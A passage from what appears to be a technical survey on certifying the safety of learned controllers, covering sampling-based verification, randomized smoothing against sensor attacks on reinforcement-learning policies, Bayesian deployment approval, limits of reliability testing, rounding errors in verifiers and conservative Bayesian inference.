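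ε-ProVe is fast. For one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it labelled 97.47 percent of the input space safe in 27 seconds and returned this portion as 2,462 regions. A separate test with a million random inputs estimated the safe share at 99.25 percent. For a small network with two input variables, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5 percent of the input space safe in 0.4 seconds, while exact enumeration took almost four hours and found that 79.1 percent was safe.

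Neither percentage gives a failure probability for an encounter. The 0.75 percent of inputs with a forbidden advisory may lie where no aircraft flies or on every aircraft's path. A wrong advisory may also have no consequences if the next one corrects it. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues therefore classify ε-ProVe and the related methods RF-ProVe and CountingProVe as step-wise.

The list of regions is more useful for a trajectory-level claim than the total. An assessor could record runs and count how often they enter regions that ε-ProVe did not label safe. The regions labelled safe would still need a formal proof, because the controller might steer into the unsafe 0.5 percent. Marzari and colleagues ran a formal verifier on two networks for which ε-ProVe had found the whole input domain safe, and it confirmed both results.

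### Dividing the confidence

If an assessor makes 100 independent inferences at 95 percent confidence, the chance that all are correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An assessor who needs all of them to be correct can apply the union bound, as with the entries of TaxiNet's matrices. If each of k inferences has an error probability of at most β/k, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most β.

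The increase in sample size is modest because the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of k. The pendulum example of Badings and colleagues has 40,000 cells and 3 actions. If each of the 120,000 cell-action pairs has 20 possible successor cells, the model contains 2.4 million probability intervals. For 99 percent confidence in all of them, each may be wrong with a probability of about 0.000000004. This requires roughly four times as many samples per pair as 99 percent confidence in a single interval.

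In Wu and colleagues' view, *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) used the same confidence parameter β at several stages of inference, so the probability of at least one error could exceed β. *DARSY*, which shares three authors with that study, explicitly divides β by the total number of intervals.

ε-ProVe also divides its confidence, but its theorem counts only the regions it returns. Every region tested is another chance for a false pass, so the count should include the regions that it later split. In practice, 3,500 samples per region leave room for about 41,000 tests at 99.9 percent confidence.

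An operator who relies on a new certificate computed from fresh data at each of 1,000 steps must further divide the allowed probability of a false certificate among them. Applying one certificate many times does not require this, because whether it is true does not change between uses.

### Infinite-time guarantees from samples

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain a guarantee for runs of unlimited length by assuming much more. The equations of motion must be known and continuous, and the range of possible disturbances must be known and bounded. The probabilities of the disturbances may be unknown, but every part of the range must have a positive probability.

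The first step, which needs no samples, is to look for a robust invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under any disturbance in the range. Without such a set, the probability of staying safe forever is provably zero from every starting state, because from any safe state some sequence of disturbances would drive the system to an unsafe one, and random disturbances would eventually include such a sequence.

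The next step is to show that the system probably reaches the invariant set. They search for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 per step until the system enters the invariant set. If h starts at β or above and cannot exceed H, the system must arrive within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, as long as the growth continues (β here is a value of h, not an error probability). For each sampled disturbance, an optimization program proves the growth condition at all relevant states instead of testing it at sampled ones. The scenario approach then shows that, at every certified state, a new disturbance satisfies the condition with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

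Each successful step leads to another certified state or into the invariant set, so this bound applies at every step until the system enters the set. The probability of reaching the invariant set safely is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, and there is no further risk once the system is inside. The cliff example would not qualify, because its road contains no invariant set.

A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients and requires 1,528 sampled disturbances for ε = 0.03 and 99.9 percent confidence. In the study's first example, the invariant set covered 10 percent of the safe area, and the certified region covered 86.9 percent. The guarantee was 0.97 for states one step from the invariant set and 0.63 for those 15 steps away. For one starting state, the infinite-time guarantee was 0.94. An earlier method by the same group gives 0.97ᵀ for T steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

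The method certifies less of the safe set as the required probability rises. For a system with six state variables, it certified 72.5 percent of the set for a probability of at least 0.5, but only 19.1 percent for at least 0.8. The implementation also requires the equations of motion, including the controller's contribution, to be polynomials, which rules out the ReLU networks in most of the other cases.

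## Reinforcement-learning policies under a perturbation budget for the whole episode

The black-box certificates, which rely on randomly sampled transitions, cannot limit the harm from an attacker who tampers with a controller's sensors, because the attacker picks the most damaging errors rather than typical ones. One defence is for the controller to add random noise to every observation. If the attacker's total disturbance over an episode (one run) is small compared with this noise, it can lower the probability of a safe run only by a limited amount.

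### Noise and a single decision

This technique, randomized smoothing, comes from work on image classifiers. Suppose a controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its observation and then brakes with probability p. If an attacker shifts the observation by a distance d, the controller still brakes with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

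The shift moves the bell curve of noisy observations by d. A set of observations that has probability p before the shift loses the most probability when it consists of everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The formula gives the probability that remains in this worst case, so it is a lower bound for any network.

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) applied smoothing to Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. They average the estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that estimates run from 0 to 1. No disturbance smaller than

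r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, this certified radius is 0.029. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the averages stayed the same, but noise also blurs the difference between actions. If the averages move to 0.72 and 0.68, the radius falls to 0.012.

### Why these certificates do not combine

If the disturbance at every step is smaller than the certified radius, no action changes and the run continues as if there were no attack. This argument fails if the radius is too small at even one step. Suppose an attacker can shift each observation by 0.02, and the radius is larger than that at every step of a 200-step run except step 40. The attacker can change the action at step 40, and the vehicle then enters states for which nobody has computed a radius. The radii for the remaining 160 steps apply only to the states in the original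 run.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the changed action may not matter. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter far less when the ball is far away than when it is about to arrive.

An attacker can also adapt during a run. The controller's first action depends on the noise at that step, and an attacker who sees this action can save the larger disturbances for runs that are already going badly. The formula for a single decision compares two bell curves of the same shape, one shifted by a fixed distance. Its proof does not apply to an adaptive attacker because the noisy observations of the whole run no longer follow a shifted bell curve.

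### Searching the tree of possible runs

CROP includes two ways to bound the total reward when an attacker can shift every observation by up to ε. The first treats the total reward as a function of the list of disturbances and smooths that function with random noise. Disturbances of size ε at each of H steps have a combined size of ε√H, and the smoothed function cannot change much over that distance, which gives a bound on the mean or a percentile of the reward. However, the function takes a fixed list of disturbances, so the argument does not by itself cover an attacker who reacts to the noise.

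The second method is a tree search. At each state, the smoothed estimates show which actions a disturbance of up to ε could cause. The algorithm follows each of these actions to the next state, repeats the process there, and takes the lowest total reward it finds. This covers attackers who react, because the tree contains every sequence of actions they could cause. But the tree can become very large. If the attacker can cause either of two actions at 20 points in each run, there are about a million runs to follow. If the environment is random, the tree must also branch on every possible outcome of each action.

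Wu and colleagues tested controllers from nine training methods on two Atari games, a highway simulation and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The certified rewards were often close to those the controllers obtained under actual attacks. No training method was the most robust in every environment. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play, so an attacker would do best to wait until it was small.

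### One budget for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the outcome of the run directly. They give the attacker a single budget B for the episode. If εₜ is the disturbance at step t, then

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker may divide this budget over the steps in any way and may use everything that has happened so far. The controller adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation at each step, which takes almost no extra computation. Suppose that without an attack, the noisy controller meets some condition on the whole run with a probability of at least p. Under any attack within the budget, this probability is at least

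Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95 and B/σ = 0.5, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) = Φ(1.645 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87. The condition can be that the total reward exceeds some threshold or that no collision occurs. Individual actions may change during the attack, and the environment need not be a Markov decision process.

This is the same formula as for a single decision, so being able to react doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues prove this by showing that no attack can push the probability below the worst case of using the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

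*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a more recent proof that makes the reason easier to see. It considers how strongly each noisy observation indicates an attack. A shift of size s contributes a normally distributed amount of evidence with variance s²/σ². The attacker can choose s based on the past, but if a dummy step at the end uses up any unspent budget, the variances always add up to B²/σ². The total evidence is then normally distributed with that variance, however the attacker timed the shifts. Telling attacked runs from normal ones is therefore at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with variance 1 and means B/σ apart, and the probability of any event can change by no more than it could between those two distributions.

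The formula multiplies small failure probabilities by a larger factor than big ones:

| Failure probability without attack | Bound for B/σ = 0.5 | Bound for B/σ = 1 | Bound for B/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.0048 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

The number of steps does not appear in the formula, but it matters if the disturbance acts at every step. An attacker who shifts every observation by 0.05σ uses a budget of 0.5σ in 100 steps, which lowers a success probability of 0.95 to 0.87, and 2σ in 1,600 steps, which lowers it to 0.36. Adding up the effects of single steps would give a much weaker result. One such shift can change a probability by up to 0.02, so the bound over 100 steps would be 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

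Increasing the noise σ lowers B/σ but also makes the controller perform worse. Suppose doubling σ reduces the success probability without an attack from 0.99 to 0.95. If the budget B equals the original σ, the guaranteed success probability falls from 0.91 to 0.87. If B is twice the original σ, it rises from 0.63 to 0.74.

### Results on control tasks and games

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, Mountain Car (in which a car must reach a destination within 999 steps) and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The Atari controllers receive images of 84 by 84 pixels. All the smoothed controllers were also trained with noise. The certificates are based on 10,000 episodes per setting and hold with 95 percent confidence. When a task has a score instead of success or failure, the method applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combines the results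 into a bound on the mean score.

In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed controllers' certified mean reward under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward of ordinary controllers under one practical attack. That attack used its budget at the steps where changing the action would reduce the reward most. Similar attacks on the smoothed controllers reduced their reward by much less than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attacks were weak.

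The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because at least one system reaches it exactly. In that system, the outcome of the run depends entirely on the first noisy observation. Most real tasks give the controller later chances to recover, so the true probability of success under attack may be well above the bound.

A round of Pong takes about 100 steps. In a full game, the certificates did not scale with its length. This is expected from the formula, because a longer game does not increase the attacker's total budget, so the tolerated disturbance per step shrinks.

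### Filters that discard noisy proposals

Many controllers have a safety filter that rejects unsafe actions. Khilji and colleagues show that the smoothing formula can fail if an assessor counts only the noisy proposals that pass such a filter.

In a simplified version of their example, the controller adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a number and keeps the result only if it is below −1 or above 1. It chooses "left" if more of the retained results are below −1 and "right" if more are above 1. When the number is −0.1, 57.6 percent of the retained results are below −1. Inserting this percentage into the ordinary formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, but increasing the number by slightly more than 0.1 changes the choice to "right".

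The formula applies to the probability of a fixed event, whereas 57.6 percent is a ratio whose denominator also changes with the shift. The correct calculation includes the discarded results in the denominator. The probabilities are then 0.184 for "left" and 0.136 for "right", and the radius is exactly 0.1. In a simulated task that involved reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, the wrong calculation overestimated the radius in all 448 test states, while the correct calculation never did.

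### Three controllers with noisy actions

Khilji and colleagues extended the episode-wide bound to controllers with filters. They trained three controllers for a simulated robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. At each step, the controller proposes an action, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and submits the result to a rule-based check. If the check rejects it, the robot takes a fallback action. Every run counts towards the result, so the filter doesn't remove any runs from the denominator.

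The certified event is that the robot incurs no safety cost before it first reaches the goal or completes 500 steps. Khilji and colleagues ran each controller once from each of 256 random seeds, which determine the starting layout. The attacker can shift the proposed actions by a total of B = 0.02 over the episode. With one proposal per step, the results were:

| Controller | Safe runs out of 256 | Safe runs that reached the goal | Lower bound without shifts | Lower bound for B = 0.02 |
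|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 78 | 0.694 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 187 | 60 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 205 | 107 | 0.670 | 0.633 |

A second version draws four proposals per step and takes the first that passes the check. Four independent proposals would double the effect of a given shift, because each one carries information about it. Khilji and colleagues avoided this by making the four proposals almost identical. The bounds were similar, at 0.568 to 0.653. The family-wise error is 0.001, so all six bounds hold simultaneously with 99.9 percent confidence.

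Most of the gap between the observed success rates and the guarantees comes from the small number of runs. Controller 1 was safe in 82.4 percent of runs. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to 69.4 percent, and allowing for the attacker lowers it by only another 3.7 percentage points. With 10,000 seeds and the same success rate, the bound would be about 77 percent. Spread evenly over 500 steps, the perturbation budget allows a shift of only 0.0009 per step, less than half a percent of the noise.

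The certificate covers shifts in the proposed action, not in the observation. To cover shifts in the observation, an assessor would need a proven limit on how much the network amplifies them. If the network could turn an observation shift into an action shift 50 times as large, the budget for observations would be 0.0004.

A robot that stands still in a safe place also counts as safe. Across all six tests, 714 of the 1,209 safe runs ended at the time limit without reaching the goal. In an earlier study, Khilji and colleagues tried to certify that the robot would reach the goal before incurring any cost, but they could not certify a probability of even 0.5. They then chose the weaker event of staying safe and tested it on new seeds, so the statistics are valid, but the guarantee is less useful. They ran no tests without noise, so how much the noise reduces performance is unknown.

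### Mapping the operating conditions

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) measure how sensor and action noise affect a controller's reliability. Their method is for buyers who receive a controller as a black box and want to know under which conditions it is reliable enough. A run fails if the robot does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. For each combination of sensor and action noise, they simulate 10,000 runs and calculate an exact binomial upper bound on the failure probability. They certify the combination if this bound is at most 0.05. The 90 percent confidence level applies jointly to all nine combinations in a grid.

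Counting only safety violations can understate how often a controller fails. In a navigation task similar to Khilji and colleagues', one controller exceeded the cost limit in 2.0 percent of runs and missed the goal in 5.8 percent. It would have passed a test of safety alone, but its combined failure rate was 7.8 percent.

Only one of the four controllers passed in this task, and it tolerated noisy actions much better than noisy sensors:

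| Sensor noise | Action noise | Failure rate | Upper bound | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.029 | 0.033 | 21.72 |
| none | 10% of range | 0.030 | 0.034 | 21.60 |
| 5% of range | none | 0.389 | 0.400 | 2.25 |
| 10% of range | none | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.97 |

Sensor noise of 5 percent raised the failure rate of controllers for a simulated four-legged robot from 0.8 to 92 percent. Unlike those of Kumar and colleagues, these controllers had not trained with sensor noise. An operator who adds smoothing noise to a finished controller may therefore lose far more performance than the certificate justifies.

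Runs with independent Gaussian noise also provide the data that the smoothing formula requires. With 10 percent action noise, the navigation controller succeeds with a probability of at least 0.966, so its guaranteed success probability is 0.91 against action shifts with B/σ = 0.5. With 5 percent sensor noise, the same calculation for observation shifts starts from 0.60 and gives a guarantee of 0.40.

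GS and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their certificates apply only to the noise they sampled. They also tested disturbances that they call adversarial, which were limited in size at each step. At a sensor limit of 0.06, the navigation controller failed in 2.9 percent of runs, whereas uniform random noise at a setting of 0.05 made it fail in 25 percent. A worst-case attack on the same scale would cause at least as many failures as the random noise, so either the scales differ or the attack was weak.

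The map is also unreliable near the threshold. In a driving task, the best controller failed in 4.60 percent of runs without noise and missed certification with a bound of 0.051. With 10 percent Gaussian action noise, it failed in 4.35 percent of runs and was certified. The difference is small enough to be chance. This controller is described in the study's text as unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in the tables it is certified in seven of the nine settings with a delay. The certificates also hold only at the tested grid points, not for the noise levels between them.

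### Outside the budget

The smoothing theorems compare runs of the same system with and without an attack, so they do not cover changes in the system itself. In the CORE-RL driving tests, a mild change to the course layout raised the best controller's failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 percent. Changes of 25 percent in mass or friction had little effect, with failure rates between 4.6 and 5.3 percent.

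A broken sensor can also exceed any realistic budget. If σ is 0.2 and a reading is wrong by 1 for 100 steps, the total disturbance is 10, or 50 times σ, so the guaranteed probability of success is practically zero.

The guarantee applies to the controller with added noise, not to the original one. Without noise, a controller that brakes whenever a reading is above 0 may change its action because of an error of 0.001, and an attacker can exploit this at every step. With noise, the same error changes the probability of braking only slightly. An operator who switches off the noise to improve performance loses the certificate. The CORE-RL runs without added noise measure the original controller, but they do not bound what an attacker could do to it.

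## A landing controller judged by test runs, and what a proof adds

The CORE-RL maps come from complete simulated runs, without any local proof. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, judge landing controllers the same way and add a rule for deciding when the runs justify approval. Each run of their simplified two-dimensional aircraft ends in a safe or unsafe landing, so the results already describe whole trajectories.

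### From landings to a decision

A landing is safe if the vehicle touches down close to the target on both legs, with its vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle within set limits. Let p be the unknown probability of a safe landing. Jiang and Yang start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before testing. Bayes' theorem combines this prior with the results to give the posterior, an updated distribution of p. After S safe and F unsafe landings, its density is proportional to p^S · (1 − p)^F. From the posterior they calculate

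q = probability that p is at least 0.95, given the results.

They approve a controller when q reaches 0.95, reject it when q falls to 0.05, and otherwise add another run. They make no decision before run 30 and stop at run 100.

If all n landings are safe, q equals 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. Ten safe landings out of ten give 0.43, and 200 out of 200 give 0.99997, although the success rate is 100 percent in both cases. Four unsafe landings in the first 30 lower q to 0.018, and the controller is rejected. With three unsafe landings, q is 0.067 and testing continues.

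The study covers two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). Jiang and Yang saved the PPO controller after every million training steps, up to 10 million, and the SAC controller after 1 and 2 million. These are eight of the twelve results:

| Controller | Safe landings | q | Decision | At run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | 0.0000 | reject | 30 |
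| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.0123 | reject | 32 |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.0000 | reject | 30 |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | none | 100 |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | reject | 30 |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | none | 100 |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.0016 | reject | 30 |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.9645 | approve | 74 |

An assessor who checked only whether the success rate exceeded 95 percent would also have approved the last PPO controller. Its q of 0.57 means that it is only slightly more likely than not to meet the requirement.

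Reward was a poor guide to safety. It generally rose during PPO training, but the share of safe landings fell from 89.8 to 78.9 percent between 2 and 4 million steps, and from 94.1 to 87.2 percent between 7 and 8 million. In samples of 100 runs, the second drop could be chance. Some landings also earned a high reward but broke a safety limit. This can happen because the reward adds up good behaviour over the whole descent, while a single hard touchdown makes a landing unsafe. Jiang and Yang show the rewards only in charts, so the size of the mismatch is hard to judge.

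The one approval, reported at run 74, does not fit the stated rule. Within 100 runs, q can first reach 0.95 only at run 58, with no failures, or at run 92, with exactly one. The reported q of 0.9645 corresponds to 99 safe landings out of 100, so the run number and q may come from different sets of runs.

Checking after every run also gives a poor controller more than one chance to pass. If its true success probability is just under 0.95, it has a probability of about 0.08 of passing at either run 58 or run 92. The study leaves measuring such false approvals to future work.

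The study also leaves the operational profile incomplete. Its simulator varies the initial altitude, speed and pitch, and adds sensor noise, actuator variation and environmental disturbances, but the study does not give their magnitudes. An operator therefore can't tell whether the approved controller was tested under mild or severe disturbances.

### The arithmetic of testing

An approved controller may still fail on one landing in 20. To support a stricter claim, an assessor needs many more runs. If n runs produce no failures, the binomial bound used earlier for verified starts gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability. A bound of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one run fails, the assessor needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the 0.0001 bound.

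If a simulated landing takes one second, 3 billion of them take 95 years on one processor, or five weeks on a thousand. That many runs is feasible with a large computing budget, but the result applies only to the simulator. As with the 0.999999 certificates, one rare hazard missing from the model can add more failure probability than the bound allows.

Official targets are at this level. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement as they quote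 it excludes software faults, and they call this exemption unreasonable wherever regulators treat other risks quantitatively.

They also show that Bayesian methods still require long tests. If a system has run for t hours without failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on another billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

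Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from the effect of past repairs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolation is even less reliable for learned controllers, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations it used to handle well. The PPO controllers became less safe at several points in training.

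According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Making rare events common

Rare-event simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In importance sampling, the assessor simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each of those runs a correspondingly smaller weight. Suppose that a landing controller crashes only in a severe gust, which occurs once in a million landings. The assessor simulates 1,000 landings, all with the gust, and 300 end in a crash. The estimated failure probability is 0.3 × 0.000001 = 0.0000003, with a standard error of about 5 percent of that value. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion landings for the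 same precision.

The cross-entropy method searches for the dangerous conditions automatically. It simulates a batch of runs, shifts the sampling distribution towards the conditions that produced the most dangerous ones, and repeats.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that methods of this kind typically need validated models or detailed data. Rare-event simulation avoids most of the computation, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If severe gusts actually occur once in 100,000 landings, the estimate in the example should be ten times higher. If a sensor fault can also cause a crash in calm air, 1,000 landings in gusts may never reveal it.

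### Proofs can be wrong

A proof that covers every trajectory would make these runs unnecessary if it were certain to be right. But the verification tool may have a bug, rounding may invalidate its calculation, the model may not match the vehicle, or the specification may leave out a danger. The safety conditions for the camera-steered drone, for example, did not mention collisions.

Rounding errors have led to false proofs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their results. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. If a collision avoidance network scores "climb" at 1.00000001 and "descend" at 1, a verifier using exact arithmetic would prove that the network chooses "climb", but in 32-bit arithmetic both scores round to 1.

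Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed an efficient search for inputs on which floating-point error violates the claims of a complete verifier, one that should always settle a question correctly. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier, which may leave questions open, gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) independently used rounding errors to break robustness certificates. It recommends interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding, so that the computed interval always contains the exact result.

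The verifier's own calculations can go wrong too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a tool that calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with two tiny weights of opposite sign. A constant of 0 means no disturbance can change the output, yet this network's answer flips when its input changes sign. The paper's certifier, whose code is formally verified, gave a small positive bound.

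Accounting for rounding errors can make a verifier much less useful. GPUPoly, which accounts for them, proved almost nothing in single precision for four of the five networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

Researchers produced most of these failures with inputs or networks chosen to expose the problem. In an ordinary run, a controller is rarely within a rounding error of a different decision, and a tiny error in a steering command usually does no harm. These failures matter more for claims such as a success probability of 0.999999, because even a small chance that the proof is faulty can exceed the one-in-a-million chance of failure it allows.

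### Weighing a proof against tests

Suppose a proof, if correct, rules out failure. Let d be the probability that the proof is wrong, and f the probability that a random run fails if it is wrong. The overall failure probability is at most d × f. With d = 0.01 and f = 0.001, this is 0.00001. If the proof only shows that the failure probability is at most b, the bound becomes b + d × f. With b = 0.000001, d = 0.001 and f = 0.01, possible error in the proof adds 0.00001 to the bound, which is ten times b.

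The value of f is hard to know. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even if assessors knew a proof to be wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very high to very low. Tests can limit the damage, because a high failure rate would probably show up in them and a low one does little harm. The probability of passing n runs and then failing the next is f(1 − f)ⁿ, which is never more than about 1/(2.72·n). After n failure-free runs, the probability that the next one fails is therefore at most about

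d/(1 − d) × 1/(2.72·n).

With d = 0.01 and 300 failure-free runs, this is 0.000012. Without the proof, the same runs support only a bound of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence.

However, the runs must be able to reveal the error. If the proof is wrong because its model omits a water current, simulations that use the same model will all succeed. Runs on real hardware, like those of the docking vehicle in its tank, can reveal errors in the model.

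The doubt d also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts from ignorance about a method and then sees it succeed in all of n cases. The expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a doubt of 0.01 from a track record alone, an assessor would need 98 comparable proofs that all turned out to be right.

### A second channel that may be perfect

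The product is easier to justify when the tests and the proof concern different components. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied this case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. A learned controller with a simple, verified emergency stop has a similar structure.

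Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability pA. Channel B is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which means it might contain no fault that could cause a critical failure. The probability that it is imperfect is pB. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, and obtain an upper bound of pA × pB on the probability that the system fails on a random demand. With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001.

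Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would give the wrong probability that both fail. Suppose that both channels handle the same 90 percent of demands perfectly, and that each fails independently on 1 percent of the difficult remainder. Each has a failure probability of 0.001, but both fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, ten times the product. Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a property of B as a whole and does not depend on which demand comes next.

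A different dependence remains, because assessors do not know pA and pB, and evidence about one may change their view of the other. Suppose they think the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements well, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.01, or badly, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.19. The product of the averages, 0.001 and 0.1, is 0.0001, but the average of the products is 0.00018, almost twice as high.

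Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels, and obtain

failure probability ≤ C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessors' average values. They suggest C = 0.00001, similar to the limits that British assessors place on such claims, and consider it feasible to establish PA down to about 0.0001 by testing. If PB is 0.01, the bound is 0.000011, almost all of it from C. A better proof for channel B would hardly improve it. The method also relies on C absorbing all the dependence between beliefs, a problem to which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned.

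### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors rarely know enough to justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that a vehicle meets its design goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to autonomous vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the design goal was a rate 100 times lower. The assessors want 95 percent confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out 90 percent confident that it meets the goal, then in the worst case it either just meets the goal, with probability 0.9, or is just worse than human drivers, with probability 0.1. Raising the odds in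 its favour from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1, takes 69 million miles without a fatality. If they start out only 10 percent confident, the factor is 171 and the requirement is 476 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million.

A proof could supply part of the initial confidence, particularly for a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning. But the saving in test miles depends on the 90 percent initial confidence being justified, and it soon disappears if the vehicle has accidents. After 43 fatalities, a claim of being 20 percent safer than human drivers requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

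Retraining also affects how many test miles are needed. If assessors are certain that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's 69 million miles count in full. If they are 99 percent confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessors have no separate 90 percent confidence in the new version.

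These calculations assume that each mile carries the same risk, independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependence by giving a run that follows a failure its own failure probability. The records must also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that without this distinction, even a deliberately cautious reading of the recorded failures can give dangerously optimistic results.

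### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

Assessors can measure part of a model's error directly. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) give a real robot and its simulator the same command in the same state and record how much their states differ one step later. After 300 random comparisons, the same binomial bound as before gives 95 percent confidence that a new difference will be no larger than the largest one recorded, with probability at least 0.99.

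They then add random disturbances up to this size to the simulator and test the controller there. The resulting controllers steered small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot past obstacles without further tuning.

The guarantee applies to one step from the sampled distribution of states and commands. Over 50 steps, the union bound allows the gap to exceed the limit in up to half of all runs. A controller may also visit states that were rare in the sample, as in the cliff example. Even if every gap stays within the limit, the simulated disturbances may be too mild. If they vary randomly by up to 1 centimetre per step and nothing corrects them, they typically total about 6 centimetres after 100 steps, whereas a constant error of 1 centimetre per step totals a metre. Comparing complete runs of the finished controller would avoid these problems, but 300 comparisons would require 300 complete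 hardware runs.

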